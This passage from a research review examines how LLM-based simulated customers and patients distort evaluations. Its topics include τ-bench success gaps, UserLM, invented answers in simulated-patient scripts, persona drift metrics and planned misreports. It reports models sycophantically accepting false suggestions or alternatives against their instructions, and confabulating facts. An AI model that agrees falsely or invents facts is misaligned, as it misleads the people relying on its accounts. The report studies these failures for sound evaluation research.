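Teja and colleagues also had the customer write down its current task, what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. With these notes, the customer succeeded in 93.4% of conversations with the suggestive assistant. Simply repeating the goal at every turn lowered the success rate from 72.6% to 64.2% with an assistant that reported only success or failure. The notes also lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Qwen3 32B.

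### Models trained to be users

Most user simulators are assistant models prompted to act as customers, so they may keep any tendency to agree that they learned in preference training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained user simulators from base models, which have had no assistant training. They took about 384,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, and trained the models on the person's messages rather than the assistant's.

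Two tests of 2,000 questions each measured how firmly the models stayed in the role of user. In the first, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A model passes if it doesn't supply one. In the second, the assistant can't answer the user's question and offers to help with something else. A model passes if it refuses the offer and keeps to its original question.

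| Model playing the user | Kept its role | Kept its intent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| UserLM 8B, trained as a user | 94.0% | 94.7% |

The second test is close to the voucher example, and GPT-4o failed it 29% of the time. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy is the cause. The last two rows offer some support, since both models come from the same Llama 3 base model, one trained as an assistant and the other as a user. But UserLM also learned from real people, who may tend to stick to their own questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The test also has no human score, and some people would accept a change of subject after hearing "I don't know".

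UserLM 8B also has the opposite fault. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations, it scored 43.8% on a measure of demands that were not in its intent, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. For example, it might insist on a particular function name. These demands are unsupported, but they aren't agreement because nobody suggested them. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic users, but the invented demands may have contributed.

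Keeping to a one-line intent is also much easier than keeping to an account with many conditions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, scored 31 simulators on how closely they resembled real people in τ-bench. UserLM 8B scored 62.0 out of 100, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

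### How simulated users distort an assistant's score

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same instructions and assistant as the simulators. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, as high as 77.8%.

The simulators were also more cooperative than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and were less likely to complain when something went wrong.

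The researchers measured style, how much information the customer shared, requests for clarification and reactions to problems. They did not count offers that customers accepted against their instructions, so the results don't show that false yeses raised the scores. As the voucher example shows, a false yes often lowers the score in a test that checks the final database. The extra successes may come mainly from customers who volunteer everything the assistant needs.

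Over-agreement can raise the score when the correct outcome is a compromise. One τ²-bench customer will pay up to $500 for two airline tickets and should drop the second passenger only if the price is higher. When it is, a customer who gives up the second ticket at the first sign of difficulty ends with the right booking and saves the assistant some work. Zheng and colleagues found that such compromises, and details revealed too early, caused many "illusory successes", in which the assistant passed although the customer had broken a rule. These made up 48 to 61% of all successes with the other designs and 34% with ARGUS. Any broken rule counted, even one that didn't help the assistant.

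*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With simulated customers, the assistant looked worse on hard retail tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than it did with people. Success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

The difference can be larger with newer models. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), GLM-4.5-Air passed 57.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 as the customer in all 12 combinations of assistant and domain. Sonnet 5 may make fewer mistakes or be easier to please, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The ranking of the assistants changed less than their scores, so a simulator may be good enough for choosing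 between two assistants even if it is unsuitable for estimating success with real customers.

### What is easier to check than in medicine

A customer's constraints are often few and explicit. "Refund to the card only" can be stored as a list of permitted refund methods with one entry. A program can then compare the assistant's offer with the list and flag a voucher because it isn't there.

The confirmation step also makes a bare "yes" easier to check, because the assistant has already listed the details of the change. A developer could compare those details with the customer's constraints and, if they conflict, block the "yes" before the assistant receives it. None of these papers tests that safeguard.

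Checking whether the voucher is in the database at the end then provides a second test. This can show that something went wrong, but not who was at fault. It also misses a false yes that the assistant never acts on.

The expected final state can also be too narrow. When real people played the customer, they judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues point out that a request can have more than one valid resolution.

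### When a change of mind is legitimate

Unlike a patient's chest pain, a customer's goal can change for a good reason during a conversation, such as when the assistant offers a voucher. A simulator that refuses every alternative will follow its goal perfectly but behave unlike many real customers. *EgoBench* (2026) scores simulated users on "resilience", meaning whether they keep to the original goal when the assistant makes recommendations or misleading suggestions. This measure is right when the goal is meant to be fixed, but it would penalise a simulated customer who accepted a better offer for a sensible reason.

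One solution is to write into the record what would change the customer's mind. Let r be the refund, v the value of the voucher and m the extra share she wants for giving up cash. She should accept if

v ≥ (1 + m) × r.

If the refund is €80 and m is 25%, she should refuse a €90 voucher and accept one worth €100. A program can still check her answer, and the assistant can still persuade her.

Another solution is to schedule changes to the user's goal. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) gives each simulated user a list of edits to make during the conversation. In an audit of 100 messages that announced such edits, 96% matched the schedule. A checker can then compare each reply with the user's goal at that point.

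Both methods require the author to foresee the reason for the change. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who asked for a female voice while setting up a voice assistant. The user accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice straight away. If a researcher wrote the record from the real user's final request, a checker would mark acceptance of the Colombian voice as a false yes, even though the real user accepted it.

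## What a record cannot settle in open conversation

A patient's case can't cover everything a student might ask, whereas a customer's record can list every refund the customer will accept. Even when the record has a relevant entry, a reply can be too indirect or vague to check against it. Real patients also get their own histories wrong, so a simulated patient who never did would be unrealistic.

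### Questions nobody wrote an answer for

A student asks the man with the cough, "Have you been abroad lately?" He answers, "No, we stayed at home this year." The student is right to ask, since travellers can pick up unusual lung infections, but the man's record has no entry on travel.

Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient*, counted the questions that a simulated patient's script did not cover. GPT-3.5 played a 48-year-old man with nausea, weight loss and constant tiredness, and 28 students interviewed him. The researchers had tried to script everything a systematic history requires, but 195 questions (23.4%) fell outside the script. The model invented answers to 110 of these and based the other 85 on something the script stated or implied.

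The researchers also judged whether each answer in the study was medically plausible for this patient.

| Basis of the answer | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the script | 576 | 2 |
| Implied by the script | 135 | 1 |
| Invented | 129 | 11 |

About 92% of the invented answers were plausible, but plausible answers can still do harm. The researchers classed 71 of the 140 as relevant or highly specific to the case, and these are the most likely to affect a diagnosis.

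Many of the implausible answers made the patient's habits sound healthier than they were. The script described an overweight man who did not exercise, but the simulated patient claimed to eat a fairly balanced diet and to have exercised regularly in the past. So a model can fill gaps in a record with socially desirable answers as well as typical symptoms.

After reading the conversations, Holderried and colleagues decided that the script needed a new entry or more detail for about half of the questions it had not fully covered, for example on diet, exercise and travel. The group's next study, *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4. The researchers examined 410 exchanges and found that only 13 (3.2%) fell wholly outside the script. They found no implausible answers.

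A fuller script may explain part of that fall. These students also had less time for unusual questions, since they had only eight minutes and typically asked 18 questions, compared with 27 or 28 in the first study. Thirteen questions are too few to show whether GPT-4 improvises better.

### Agreement without a yes

When the man is asked "How long has the chest pain lasted?", he answers, "Since Monday." He has accepted a symptom that his record rules out, although his reply contains neither "yes" nor "pain". A checker can catch this by combining the question with the reply.

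Other replies are harder to classify. Suppose the student says, "That chest pain must be frightening," and the man answers, "I'm mostly worried about missing work." He neither confirms the pain nor corrects the student, who will probably write down that he has it.

One possible test is whether the reply would still make sense if the assumption were false. By this test, "Since Monday" counts as agreement, but "I'm mostly worried about missing work" does not. The test misses some replies that mislead the student. A stricter rule would count every false assumption that the patient leaves unchallenged, but it would penalise the patient for letting a remark pass, as people often do. The two rules can give quite different error rates for the same conversation, so researchers need to state which one they used.

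False agreement matters more when it confirms a summary. At the end of the interview, the student says, "So you've had a cough, a fever and some chest pain, and you take metformin. Is that right?" The man replies, "Yes, that's about it." He has accepted three true claims and one false one, when a careful patient would have corrected the student's notes. Testers could end every interview with a summary that contains one false item, to see whether the patient notices an error among accurate statements.

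### Feelings and vague complaints

A checker needs to know the purpose of the interview as well as the contents of the record. For example, a student might say, "It sounds as though this has been getting you down," and the patient might answer, "I suppose it has." If his record has no entry about mood, the claim is unsupported. It may be little more than politeness in an interview about a cough, but it could count as a symptom in an interview about depression.

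Emotional replies are also hard for LLM judges to assess. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge compared simulated therapy patients with their personas. One patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and puts his successes down to luck. When Alex said he felt he was living on borrowed time and that one wrong move would bring everything down, the judge marked this as inconsistent, on the grounds that Alex should attribute success to luck rather than fear catastrophic failure. Most readers would probably see that fear as typical of imposter syndrome.

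Human raters were not a reliable standard either. On the therapy conversations, pairs of raters agreed about 75% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.26.

Vague complaints pass a check against the record too easily. "I just don't feel right" is compatible with almost any illness. A patient who said nothing else would never contradict the record, but the student would learn almost nothing from him.

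### Keeping an invented fact

Early in the interview, the student asks who is at home, and the man says, "Just my wife." Twenty questions later, the student asks whether anyone can look after him, and he answers, "No, I live alone." The record contains nothing about a wife or living alone, so checking the answers against it can't show which one to keep.

The system needs a log of what the patient has invented. After each draft, it could take these steps:

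1. Split the draft into claims, using the question as well as the reply.
2. Reject any claim that contradicts the record or the log.
3. For each claim that neither supports, check whether the case author allows improvisation on that subject.
4. If so, add the claim to the log and note whether the student suggested it.
5. Give the model both the record and the log before its next reply.

Such a log would keep the wife in the story but, like *VeriSim*'s list of earlier statements, it could also preserve a false yes. If the man confirms swollen ankles and the system logs them, every later mention of the swelling will count as supported. If the student then asks four follow-up questions about the ankles, all five answers contain unsupported claims when checked against the original record. Adding the log to the check leaves only the first answer counted as an error, an 80% drop, even though the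 student is misled just as badly.

Checking the record before the log doesn't solve this, because the record has nothing about ankles. The third step has to resolve it. A case author might allow free improvisation about family, pets and holidays, but require a fixed answer or "I'm not sure" for unlisted symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. Some subjects fall between the two. For example, an improvised wife is harmless background, but she becomes medically relevant if the student asks whether anyone at home has been ill.

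The author must also decide whether to keep the log for the next student. If each student starts with an empty log, one may hear that the man has a wife and another that he lives alone. If they share a log, a false yes given to one student becomes part of the case for every later student. It is safer to review the log between classes and move only approved facts into the record, much as Holderried and colleagues used their students' questions to improve the script.

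### Drift over long conversations

Even with a detailed record, a model can move away from its character as a conversation gets longer. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this in three roles: a therapy patient, a student and a partner in casual conversation. Let P be the persona, r_t the model's reply number t, and T the number of replies. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x and 0 if it doesn't. The three measures are

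prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t),

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t),

Q&A consistency = (1/(TK)) Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_{t,k}).

The first compares each reply with the persona. The second compares it with all the character's earlier replies and takes the minimum, so a clash with any one of them gives the reply a score of zero. For the third, a language model writes K questions about the persona. Here a_k is the persona's answer to question k, and â_{t,k} is the answer a reader would infer from the conversation up to reply t.

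These measures treat a false yes very differently. Suppose the man wrongly confirms chest pain in the sixth of 20 replies, nobody mentions it again, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | 95% | One reply in 20 contradicts the record |
| Line-to-line | 100% | No reply contradicts an earlier one |
| Q&A, asking only about chest pain | At most 25% | The inferred answer is wrong from the sixth reply to the last |

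If the man corrected himself in the twelfth reply, his line-to-line score would fall to 95%, because the correction contradicts the false yes, but his Q&A score could rise to 70%. The Q&A measure is the most useful of the three for hallucinated agreement because it reflects how long the student is left with the wrong fact.

In the experiments, as conversations got longer, line-to-line consistency rose for two of the three small models while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The researchers suggest that replies departing from the persona tend to agree with one another. A log of invented facts could produce the same pattern.

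Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The model held whole conversations and was rewarded for each reply the judge found consistent with the persona. The table shows its prompt-to-line consistency when it played a therapy patient.

| Length of conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 73.8% | 95.3% |
| 20 lines | 68.0% | 90.0% |
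| 40 lines | 63.8% | 88.4% |
| 60 lines | 57.1% | 87.7% |

Training greatly reduced the drift but did not remove it. Imitating example conversations lowered average consistency in this role from 65.7% to 56.1%. Larger models were not always more consistent. Without this training, Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9% as a patient and Qwen3 32B scored 45.9%, although both scored about 95% or more as students. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent in longer casual conversations, so length does not always reduce consistency.

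As with the goal tracker for simulated customers, the same method produced both the rewards and the final scores, which may exaggerate the improvement. The researchers report that human raters also saw an improvement. But the personas mostly describe feelings and habits, so the results provide little evidence about whether training would stop a simulated patient from confirming a symptom it doesn't have.

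Rewarding consistency can also make a simulated patient too rigid. The researchers wanted to prevent patients with depression from becoming "cured" after a few turns, but they acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. A patient should be able to see something differently by the end of a good therapy session. The judge can recognise such a change only if the persona allows for it, as with a customer who has a sensible reason to change her goal.

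### Patients who are wrong about themselves

So far, this report has treated any departure from the record as an error, but real patients' accounts also differ from their records. *Recalling Pain and Other Symptoms* describes a study of people who had been in hospital during the previous year. When interviewers asked after a delay of 40 weeks, nearly 20% failed to report the stay.

People can also accept symptoms that someone suggests to them. In one experiment in *The residual effect of feigning*, 28 students filled in a list of psychiatric complaints. The researchers then asked them to explain why they had reported two symptoms that they had not reported. The question took the symptoms for granted, much as "How long has the chest pain lasted?" does, and 57% of the students didn't notice the mistake. These students tended to report the symptoms when given another chance.

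Politeness may not be the only reason people agree with a suggestion. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* describes an experiment in which a bogus computer program gave 80 people false feedback about their symptoms. Using a program reduced the social pressure to agree, but, as the title indicates, suggestion could still worsen the symptoms people reported.

These experiments show that people sometimes agree with false suggestions, but the results don't give a rate that a simulated patient should copy. The researchers misled people about their own earlier answers on mild psychological complaints. Those are easier to doubt than chest pain, so a patient without chest pain has more reason to reject a false suggestion about it.

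Patients in ordinary consultations also give other kinds of unreliable report. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 conversations with difficult patient behaviour from real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese. Patients contradicted themselves in 91, made false medical claims in 65, diagnosed themselves in 275 and resisted care in 261. In one example, a family had given a baby a little millet porridge but then denied introducing any new foods. Because the researchers selected conversations for these behaviours, the counts don't show how common the behaviours are.

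### A fair test or a realistic one

The case for strict fidelity is that everyone should face the same patient. Suppose a simulated patient has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming chest pain. In a class of 30, about six students will hear a different history than the other 24 do. If those six make the wrong diagnosis, the examiner can't tell whether they reasoned badly. The same problem affects comparisons between doctor models. Strictness also doesn't have to make a patient much less lifelike, since *VeriSim*'s checks lowered realism only slightly.

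The argument for controlled infidelity is that practising only with accurate patients doesn't prepare a doctor for real ones. When Li and colleagues had doctor models write the next reply in their conversations, every model mishandled some of the 91 contradictions. Llama 3.1 8B mishandled 24 and GPT-5 mishandled two. Often the model accepted one of the two statements without asking which was right. The researchers then continued the conversations in which any model had failed, and the models corrected only four of 189 failures. A test with perfectly consistent patients would not reveal this weakness.

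A test should include ordinary patients as well as unreliable ones, because otherwise a doctor model could score well by treating every patient as unreliable. When the researchers warned GPT-4 about the four kinds of failure, its failures fell from 30 to one, but its unnecessary corrections of ordinary patients rose from three to 45.

The two positions can be reconciled, because most of the unfairness comes from chance rather than from the misreport itself. The test can be both fair and realistic if every student meets the same misreport and can uncover the truth with the same question.

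A case author could even script the patient to agree with a leading question. When the student says, "You've been getting breathless, haven't you?" the patient replies, "I suppose so." If the student then asks how he manages on the stairs, he says he climbs them without trouble. Every student who asks the leading question gets the same misleading answer and can discover the mistake by following up. This would teach the danger of leading questions better than a patient who always resists them, but it would be a poor choice for an examination that leaves no time to follow up.

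### Writing the misreport down

A checker can't recognise an intended misreport from the patient's words alone. "No, I don't take anything" could be a planned concealment or an ordinary false denial. The case therefore has to state both the truth and the planned departure from it. For the man with the cough, it might include this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| True fact | Takes metformin |
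| Planned misreport | Says he takes no regular medicines |
| When he gives it | The student asks about medicines in general |
| When he corrects it | The student asks about diabetes or tablets for blood sugar |

If the student asks, "So no regular medicines?", the checker should now accept "No, none." The same answer to "Nothing for diabetes?" is an error, because the man should then mention the metformin. Confirming chest pain is an error in either case, since the author planned no misreport about it.

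An instruction such as "be forgetful" doesn't specify which omissions are intended, so the checker would have to accept almost any omission or count all of them as errors. "Be easily led" is worse, because the checker could then accept every false agreement as in character.

Researchers can then separately report the share of planned misreports that the patient delivered at the right moment and the share of replies with an unplanned error. If they combined these rates into a single fidelity score, a patient who ignored the persona and told the truth throughout might score higher than one who followed the script.

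### Making a patient vague or impaired

Vagueness should be the easiest kind of unreliability to add safely, because it removes detail without changing the facts. *Think Like a Doctor* instructs its patient to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, how long it has lasted, how it began, and what makes it better or worse. In the comparison described earlier, physicians preferred this patient in 46.3% of cases and the original, more detailed simulator in 24.4%. Both replies in each pair followed the same conversation, so differences in earlier answers could not explain the preference.

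Two physicians also read ten full conversations. They found the vagueness plausible but noticed that some patients abruptly disclosed a symptom late in the conversation and that others offered their own diagnosis. One patient said the problem "seems related to my previous clot problem". That could be realistic, but it could also give the doctor a clue that their questions had not elicited.

This patient rarely contradicted its profile, but that is only weak evidence that its answers preserved the case, because vague answers contain little that could contradict the profile. A stronger test would be to ask, "Where exactly does it hurt?" and check whether the patient gives the recorded location.

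Cognitive impairment is harder to simulate, because it can change the facts as well as the amount of detail. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, adjust the model's internal activity instead of relying on instructions. They compare this activity for impaired and healthy versions of the same prompts and replies, and average the difference to obtain a direction for each deficit, such as poor memory or attention. As the model writes each word or part of a word, the system changes the internal state h to

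h′ = h + z · v,

where v is the scaled direction for the deficit, and z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. A higher s therefore makes the impairment appear more often.

The researchers applied this method to Qwen3 8B and had human therapists interview the patients. Human judges identified the intended deficit in 82% of conversations, compared with 70% for the best prompt-based method. In 28% of conversations, they also saw a deficit the patient wasn't meant to have, so the method does not always isolate one deficit. The judges' rankings of conversations by severity closely matched the intended order, with a score of 0.92 out of 1.

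This is good evidence that the method can control how impaired a patient seems, but not that it preserves the facts of the case. The interviews were mostly about daily life, and the researchers had removed diagnostic information from the patients' profiles. Zhang and colleagues say they have yet to test structured history-taking.

This method also differs from a written misreport because the probability s controls how often the system intervenes, but not which facts the intervention affects. At the same setting, the man might forget what he had for breakfast or wrongly confirm chest pain. One remedy would be to add the stricter design described earlier, in which the system chooses the answer from the record and the model only phrases it in an impaired way. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the same history at several values of s and count unplanned changes to the facts, alongside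 the judges' ratings of how impaired the patient seemed.
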